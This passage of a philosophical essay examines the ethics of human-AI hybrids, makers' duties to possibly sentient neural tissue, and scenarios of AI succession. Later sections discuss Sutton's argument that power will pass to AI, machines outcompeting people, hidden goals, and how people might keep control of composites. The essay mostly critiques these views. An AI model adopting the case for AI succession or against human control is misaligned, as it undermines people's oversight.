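A proportionate rule could avoid a ban by requiring researchers to use as few cultures and as little stimulation as the research question allows, and to give a stronger justification as the evidence of sentience grows. Research into epilepsy would justify more risk than a demonstration of neurons playing Doom. The burden would be light at present because, on Birch's evidence, the cultures are unlikely to be sentience candidates. A laboratory that made larger or more brain-like tissue would have to reconsider.

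Schwitzgebel and Garza also urge caution where theories of consciousness disagree, and in their 2015 paper they went further and recommended that designers avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear. For hybrids with nervous tissue, this advice would rule out much work, including medical research that Birch would allow with safeguards. The advice is more reasonable for entertainment, because a company can make a game without neurons.

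Their 2015 paper also recommends that an AI's appearance encourage users to treat it as it deserves. They imagine a passenger who lets a stranger drown to save ASIMO, a cute Honda robot that feels nothing. People could care too little about neurons on a chip because they look like equipment in a server rack, or too much if a crying face on a screen made them look like a child. Neither appearance is evidence of what the neurons feel.

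### What makers owe

If a hybrid has interests, its makers might say it should be grateful to exist. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine. When the robot protests, the owner replies that it owes him its life.

They compare him to Ana and Vijay, who have a child and look after him happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide to buy a boat instead of paying for his upbringing, and they kill him painlessly. They say he has nothing to resent, because they wouldn't have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Ana and Vijay have plainly done something terrible, even though their son had a good life and would not have existed without them.

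Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers owe more to their creations than to strangers. Makers who deliberately create a being that needs support take on responsibility for its welfare. They may also choose its features, such as how happy it usually is, which makes them responsible for the results. Someone who buys or adopts such a being takes on similar duties.

The argument is most convincing for a being that cannot support itself. A hybrid that needs electricity, nutrients and a technician has those needs because somebody made it that way, whereas a stranger in need usually has other people who could help, and nobody else caused her need.

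How much makers owe also depends on what they have made. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, compare makers' duties to an owner's duties to a pet or a parent's to a child. If neurons on a chip could feel discomfort but had no idea of a future, their makers would owe them something like the care owners owe a pet. If the neurons felt nothing, their makers would not owe them this care, even if the makers had become attached to them.

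The argument from features applies to a surgeon who fits an implant to an adult, but the argument from existence doesn't, because the surgeon didn't create the patient. Rita Leggett came to depend on a device designed by a company, and a company that makes someone dependent on its device bears some responsibility for what happens when they lose it. This supports Cassinadri and Ienca's case for maintaining such devices, though it doesn't show how much a company must spend.

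### Who the parents would be

Suppose the company that bought Anna Weiss's cells uses them to grow a much larger tissue, which most experts come to regard as sentient. Weiss supplied the cells, an engineer designed the training, an AI system worked out where to put the electrodes, and the company decided to make the product and receives the income. There is no settled rule for dividing parenthood among them.

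In human families, a genetic tie is neither necessary nor clearly sufficient for parental duties. Adoptive parents have all the duties of parents without being genetically related to the child. Many countries don't treat a man who donates sperm through a clinic as the legal father, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people think even a donor has a special reason to help the resulting child.

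Weiss gave skin for epilepsy research, so her connection to the tissue is weaker than that of a sperm donor, who knows he is helping to make a child. She may want to know how the tissue is doing, and it would be reasonable to let her speak for it, but she shouldn't have to pay for its care. Her position would be different if she had given the cells to make a sentient being.

The company has the strongest duties because it chose to make the tissue, controls its surroundings and can afford to look after it. The engineer also has duties, such as refusing to design training that would probably be painful, but she can't maintain the tissue by herself if she loses her job.

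The AI system helped to cause the result, but it has no duties unless it can understand reasons and act on them. Calling it a parent would also give the company an excuse to avoid its own duties. An AI system that could understand and fulfil its duties might share in the care, and might then have a claim to moral status of its own. Such a robot could be a parent to Levy's imagined child by raising her, even though it gave her no genes.

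A child is owed complete care even when its parents share the duty. If the company and the engineer both have duties to the tissue, each must provide whatever care the other doesn't. NeuroVista and Second Sight both stopped supporting their implants when money ran short. Before a company makes a being that might be sentient, it should therefore set aside money for the being's care and name somebody who will take over if the company stops providing it.

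### Parents, owners and the law

An owner may sell a thing, use it up or throw it away, but a parent has power over a child for the child's benefit and must give up that power as the child becomes able to decide. Pets fall somewhere between the two, since people can sell a dog but may not torture it. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that giving an AI with a human-like mind a lower moral status because it is legally property would be about as odious as doing the same to a human slave.

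Someone can own part of a hybrid without owning the whole. Neuralink does not own Noland Arbaugh, though it may own the patents and software behind his implant. But if a person can't work, speak or remember without a part, whoever controls that part has much of the power a master would have. The law could limit this power without abolishing ownership of the part, for instance by forbidding a company to switch off a working implant over an unpaid bill, or by making it share its repair manuals if it closes.

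Most legal systems treat human beings as legal persons and almost everything else as things. A human being remains a legal person however many implants she has. In 2004 the artist Neil Harbisson, who has an antenna fixed to his skull, persuaded Britain's passport office to accept a photograph that showed it, but this gave him no new legal status as a cyborg.

A reader's comment on *The stakes of AI moral status* notes that Idaho and Utah have laws denying personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to non-human animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but mainly so that people could claim compensation for damage the robots caused. The European Union has not created such a status.

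These measures don't settle who has moral status. Legal personhood doesn't depend on the ability to feel, since companies have it and dogs do not. It is unclear whether a law about "artificial intelligence" would cover living human neurons that a computer trains. A legislature could protect such neurons without making them legal persons, as it protects laboratory animals, by requiring a licence and inspections and making a named person responsible for their care.

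## Hybrid and purely artificial successors compared

People can care for the hybrids they make only while people still have some power. Several writers expect something more capable to succeed humanity eventually, but they disagree about whether this successor should keep a living human part. A hybrid successor would be a population of composites or cyborgs, while a purely artificial one would consist of machines that don't need people.

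### Four attitudes to succession

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that robots would reason as well as people by about 2040. He wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

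Moravec imagined that people would survive for a time, living in comfortable retirement on taxes from automated companies. Only humans, not robots, would be able to vote. Anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with enough money to set up a home in space.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award, also welcomes succession. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that it is inevitable.

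1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to AI-augmented people. In a talk in February 2026, he urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position.

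The four steps make succession plausible, but not inevitable. People have sometimes held back a technology without a world government. For example, nobody has credibly reported a cloned human baby, decades after scientists cloned a sheep. The most intelligent people are also seldom the most powerful, so greater intelligence may not be enough to bring power, though a very large advantage might be. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because people who refused succession would be succeeded anyway.

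In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that merging with machines was probably the best case for people. He thought two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other. Without a merge, he thought, people might be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. His idea of merging included both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot.

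Elon Musk's case for merging is more about keeping up with AI. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, quote his remark that people can avoid becoming obsolete through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". He founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers. Altman, who runs OpenAI, has now also started a brain-interface company, Merge Labs, which would connect people to AI. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs in January 2026.

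Other writers reject both kinds of successor. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even Altman's good outcome would mean the end of the human species. The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 essay with Altman's statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The two statements are compatible if merging is a kind of augmentation, though people may not be able to undo a merge the way they can stop using a tool.

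### Whose values would survive

A composite begins with a person who already has human values. She knows what pain is like and probably loves somebody, and no engineer had to program this. The developers of a purely artificial successor have to get its values right, and a mistake might not become obvious until the machines are in charge.

But human values do not guarantee decency. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of them. A tyrant who merged with an AI system would be a more capable tyrant. Patel also suggested that developers could give AI good values much as parents do with children, without deciding in advance everything the children will do.

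Moravec expected both kinds of successor to keep their original values for a while. He describes people who become machines in space ("ex-humans") and meet automated companies that no longer have human owners ("ex-companies"). Each has basic principles that it rarely changes. He thought ex-humans would probably stay decent, because few would choose to become psychopaths, and ex-companies would keep much of the corporate law that people had built into them. A good reputation would also help both find partners. But the principles would occasionally change, and those that worked best would spread. If selection favoured ruthlessness, ex-humans would eventually become ruthless too, although their human origin would delay the change.

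Today's language models learn from human writing, so they inherit something from people. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) expects later systems to learn mainly from their own experience. He told Patel that the game-playing program AlphaZero improved on its predecessor AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge. If he is right about the technology, future machines will inherit less from people, which weakens the case for calling them offspring. Sutton says that we can choose whether to regard AI as part of humanity. That choice would not affect whether the machines inherited anything from people, which is a question of fact.

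A human part gives a hybrid successor a better start, as long as the person is reasonably decent and continues to influence what the hybrid does.

### Whether the person survives the merger

Merging seems to offer people a chance to survive, which a purely artificial successor can't. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that radical merging would achieve this. In a Nautilus extract from her 2019 book, she argues that people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without realising it.

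Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years. Whether the customer survives the process depends on what a person is.

- If a person is essentially her brain and body, she ceases to exist as the clinic replaces her brain.
- If she is essentially a soul, she survives only if the soul stays with the new system, and nobody knows how to check.
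- If she is essentially her memories, beliefs and character, she survives if the process preserves enough of them. An enhancement that greatly changes her memory or personality could still end her life.
- If there is no self, there was never anyone whose survival was at stake.

Many supporters of merging hold a version of the psychological view on which a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can run on different computers. Schneider tests this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan he finds himself still in the scanner and still ill, while the android goes off to live his life. Both have his pattern, but they can't both be Jake, since one may die while the other lives. So having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person.

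A supporter could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner does, so he is Jake. This solves the problem, but Schneider points out that it means the android can't save him. The same difficulty affects Moravec's suggestion that someone leaving Earth might be allowed to leave behind a copy of himself, adjusted to prefer staying. At most one of the two would be the person who made the decision.

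Gradual replacement avoids the simplest form of this objection, because two Jakes never exist at the same time. Schneider's opponents can also point out that the matter in everyone's body changes over the years. Derek Parfit thought that identity was not what matters in survival. If Jake's memories, plans and affections continue in someone, that may be about as good for him as ordinary survival, even if there is no answer to who is "really" Jake.

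If these replies are all a customer has to go on, they are gambling that a particular philosophical theory is true. Turner and Schneider write that knowingly giving up an essential property would be "tantamount to suicide". They want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute to customers, as drug companies explain side effects. They also provisionally recommend biological enhancements over those that replace parts of the brain.

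Their argument is mostly about replacement. Noland Arbaugh still has his whole brain, and nobody seriously doubts that he is the person who had the operation. A modest hybrid therefore preserves the person about as well as any medical device does, but that person will still grow old and die. Merging gives people a longer future only if it replaces the parts that wear out, and such replacement raises the most serious doubts about identity.

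If purely artificial successors left people alone, everyone alive could live out a normal life. The loss would be that no more people followed them. A parent who cares about having descendants may mind this very much, even if she doesn't want to live forever.

### The risk that nobody is conscious

As long as a composite contains a working human brain, somebody in it is conscious, but nobody knows whether a purely artificial successor would be. If consciousness requires living tissue, machines could build cities and prove theorems without anyone enjoying any of it. Many people would consider that little better than an empty universe.

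Keeping a human part is a reasonable precaution while people don't know whether machines can be conscious. It would be unnecessary if the right organisation is enough for consciousness, because suitably built machines would then be conscious too. A more serious difficulty is that the precaution lasts only as long as the brain does. If chips can't support experience, someone who replaces the relevant parts of her brain with them becomes what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

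Schneider proposes a "chip test". After surgeons use a chip to replace damaged tissue in a part of the brain that supports consciousness, doctors could ask the patient whether she has lost any experience. If she reports that half her visual field has gone, and no better chip restores it, chips of that kind may be unable to support consciousness. The test would be much less useful if the chip kept the patient talking normally while her experience faded, because she would report that all was well.

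Turner and Schneider stress that whether a person survives uploading is a separate question from whether the upload is conscious. An uploaded copy of Jake might be fully conscious and still not be Jake. A society that mainly wanted to avoid an unconscious future could accept that result, but Jake might not.

### Twenty-five doublings

By Lo and Zhao's estimate, at least 25 AI generations pass in each human generation. If an artificial population doubled in every training cycle, then over one human generation it would multiply by

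2²⁵ = 33,554,432,

or about 33.6 million. Composites that each include a whole person can become more numerous only when somebody is born. If every couple had six children and all of them survived to have children of their own, the number of composites would triple in each generation. At that rate, they would need nearly sixteen generations, or about 440 years, to grow as much as the artificial population did in one.

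The figure of 33.6 million is not a forecast. A thousand AI systems that doubled 25 times would become 33.6 billion, about four for every person now alive. If each used a kilowatt, they would need nearly ten times the world's present electricity supply. A shortage of chips or power would stop the doubling long before they reached that number. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports Sutton's view that superintelligent agents are several decades away, and that agents which design and replicate things without prompting will take longer still.

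However, a limit on the total doesn't remove the difference in speed. If there were only enough power for 131 million systems, a thousand systems would reach that limit after 17 doublings. A child born at the start would be seventeen by then if the systems doubled once a year, or four if they doubled four times a year. The machines could therefore use all the available capacity before any new composite had grown up.

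Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe how wages could fall towards the cost of running a machine, which is too little for a person to live on, if people keep making digital minds for as long as the minds earn more than they cost. A hybrid would be more productive than an unaided person, but it would still have a human body to feed and house. Its employer would save money by replacing it with a machine unless the human part added enough value to cover those costs.

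A composite could respond by growing instead of reproducing. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts that each person will direct something like a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand. Suppose a woman starts with one AI system and the number doubles in each cycle. If she spends eight hours a day supervising them, then after ten cycles each of her 1,024 systems gets about 28 seconds of her attention a day. After 25 cycles, each gets less than a thousandth of a second. Her composite has grown as fast as its artificial rivals, but almost all of it is now machine.

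The number of minds also affects moral claims. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds have moral status, they could deserve a very large share of the world's resources because there are so many of them. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, so the choice would be between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life. Ignoring the digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but giving them everything they seemed owed could be a disaster for people. Aid might not settle their claims either, because new minds could keep appearing until it was again barely enough for each.

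*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate the idea that a single digital mind might gain more from a given resource than any person could with the idea that many minds might collectively have a stronger claim. The distinction matters because someone who refuses to add up small claims can resist the argument from numbers while accepting that each digital mind counts.

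She would find it harder to resist in politics, because elections do add people up. In a country with 50 million human voters, a thousand digital minds with equal voting rights would become the majority after sixteen doublings. Parents of composites can add only one voter per child, after an eighteen-year wait. A hybrid population would therefore be much easier to fit into a democracy if each composite counted as one citizen. If the machine parts turned out to have interests of their own, the same problem of numbers would arise within each composite.

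Shulman and Bostrom want people to reform their institutions and plan in advance which kinds of digital mind to create. For example, a law could limit copying, or give a vote only to minds that had existed for eighteen years. A limit on copying could keep an artificial population from growing as fast as it can, but somebody would have to enforce it everywhere, whereas human births are slow without any law.

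### Who steers the composite

Altman hoped that merging would prevent a conflict between people and machines. It would do so only if nearly everyone merged, and even then hybrids could fight each other, as people do. Merging would also work as a way of controlling AI only if the person made the decisions.

Altman's own examples suggest otherwise. To show that the merge had already begun, he wrote that phones tell people what to do, that social media determines how they feel, and that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. If this is merging, the machine, or the company behind it, has had much of the control.

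Supporters of brain interfaces hope that a faster connection would help people keep up with AI. Nick Bostrom gave three reasons for doubt in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide, summarises. Implants carry substantial health risks, people's existing ways of getting information in and out of the brain are hard to improve on, and the brain is probably limited by other parts of its work, such as understanding the information. If an implant delivered a contract to a lawyer in a millisecond, the lawyer would still need time to understand it.

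The health risks may shrink as surgery improves, and some devices need no surgery. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, adds that an implant that only supplies information would have to be much better than a phone or a screen before most people wanted one. A good enough product could overcome that reluctance. The brain's speed is the lasting problem. A composite that waits for the person to understand and approve each decision will be slower than a purely artificial rival, but if it doesn't wait, the person is no longer making those decisions.

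A person might direct the machine part of a composite the way the head of a large company directs its staff, by setting goals, appointing managers and checking a sample of the results. The head of a company doesn't approve every decision, but she can still be in charge. This is probably the best argument for merging as a means of control, but delegation works only if the person in charge can tell when her managers are misleading her. The head of a company may be warned by staff who think at her speed, whereas the person in a composite would rely on warnings from other AI systems, which she would also have to trust. This kind of control also doesn't require an implant, since she could direct the same systems from a desk.

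Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat a person and an AI system as one thinking unit, in which each limits the other, rather than treat AI as an outside agent that people must restrain. The person sets goals and makes judgements of value, and the system finds patterns and works through possibilities. They say this could fail because people who rely on automated advice become worse at noticing its errors, and may lose the skills they would need to check it. People also hand over their judgement without reflecting on it, which Gutoreva and colleagues call "cognitive surrender". They want AI systems to give reasons, indicate uncertainty and draw on varied sources. These precautions are sensible, but the paper argues for them without testing whether they work.

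Researchers could test whether the person or the AI system controls a hybrid's decisions. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the system's suggestions. This is not quite enough, because someone who follows good advice may be using excellent judgement. A better test would plant errors in some of the advice. If people followed the bad advice as readily as the good, the system would be making the decisions, but if they caught most of the serious errors, they would still be in control, at least on problems they could understand.

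Sutton told Patel about a related danger for digital minds, which could take in hidden goals along with outside knowledge and be changed or destroyed by them. He was thinking of an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn and then tries to reabsorb them, but a person who connected her brain closely to an AI system would face the same risk. At present she can read a suggestion and reject it, but if it felt like her own idea or desire, she might have no reason to question it. A closer connection could therefore weaken her control while making her feel she had more.

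### The claim that only symbiosis is stable

A more hopeful view is that people and AI will look after each other because each needs the other. Spiritus Dei (2023), in *Symbiotic self-alignment of AIs*, proposes training AI systems on the fact that people build them, program them and supply their electricity. The systems would then learn that harming people would endanger their own future.

This has the same weakness as Butler's argument for kindness. A machine trained to value people because they ran the power stations would lose that reason once other machines ran them. Spiritus Dei offers no experiment or model to show that such training would produce lasting concern for people.

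Some advocates go further and claim that symbiosis is the only stable arrangement, usually by ruling out the alternatives. They argue that open conflict ends when one side wins. People can't keep very capable machines as servants forever, because whoever gives their machines more freedom will do better, and isolating the machines fails for the same reason. If a machine rules everybody, people lose their influence and may eventually disappear.

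The argument against rule by machines shows that people would dislike it, but not that it would be unstable. It might last for a very long time without people. The claim that symbiosis is the only stable arrangement therefore has to mean that it is the only stable one in which people still matter. This is much less reassuring, because nothing guarantees that there will be such an arrangement.

Competition is supposed to undermine the other arrangements, but it would also affect partnerships. Suppose a partnership starts out the same size as a rival that doesn't wait for human approval, and that waiting leaves the partnership a tenth smaller at the end of each training cycle than it would otherwise have been. After 25 cycles, it would be about 7 per cent of the rival's size. A law could require every company to wait, but then the partnership's stability would depend on the law, and the same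 law might also have kept the machines as servants.

Advocates often cite the mitochondrion as evidence that symbiosis is stable, but one lasting partnership is weak evidence that partnerships in general last. Biologists know about it because it survived, and the many microbial associations that broke up have left little trace. Advocates would need a model in which a population of partnerships resists invasion by machines that have dropped their human part, under assumptions that fit real companies. Lo and Zhao's model comes closest, but in it selection stops favouring help for people well before machines become fully independent.

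### A lasting alternative or a stage

Most pressures on a hybrid population push it towards becoming purely artificial. The human part reproduces slowly, takes a lot of resources to support and is hard to upgrade. Each hybrid could gain an advantage by handing a little more of its work to the machine, so people could disappear without anybody deciding that they should.

Moravec described a future in space where ex-humans and ex-companies would keep redesigning themselves and trading improvements until their different origins became hard to see. They would rebuild themselves more than they reproduced. Sutton likewise told Patel that an age of design is replacing an age of replication, and that AIs may design other AIs. In such a population, whether an individual began as a person or as a company's delivery software would be only a matter of history. Bernal had already suggested in 1929 that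 his mechanised people might end up with no organic material at all.

A hybrid population could last longer if the human part contributed something that machines lacked. Hyperdimensional suggests that AI may need people's tacit knowledge, which they use but can't write down, and that a closer connection to the brain could give AI access to it. But once one machine has acquired a skill, others can copy it, so the connection could make people less necessary. To remain useful, people would have to keep learning new things that machines couldn't learn as easily themselves.

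The other possibility is that people deliberately keep the human part. They might value it for its own sake, as people value handmade furniture or ordinary childbirth, and be willing to give up some growth for it. Moravec's plan relies on such a choice. Voters on Earth would allow people to improve their biology within broad human limits, and would send away anyone who wanted to go further. These limits would let human life continue without competing with much faster machines.

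The plan's weakness lies beyond Earth, where Moravec expected development to be quicker. He warned that others there might take slower beings' matter and energy for different uses, and thought this might be the usual fate of people who waited too long to leave. He also suggested requiring the automated companies to defend the planet, but their rivals would face fewer restrictions and grow faster.

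Keeping the human part on Earth also raises a problem of freedom. Hyperdimensional supports letting each person decide whether to merge, but doubts that markets alone would let anyone refuse. If merged workers got all the jobs, people might merge just to earn a living, and then replace more of themselves for the same reason. Protecting those who refused would require giving them an income or reserving some work for them. A rule that stopped composites from replacing their last human parts would also stop some who were dying and saw replacement as their only chance to live.
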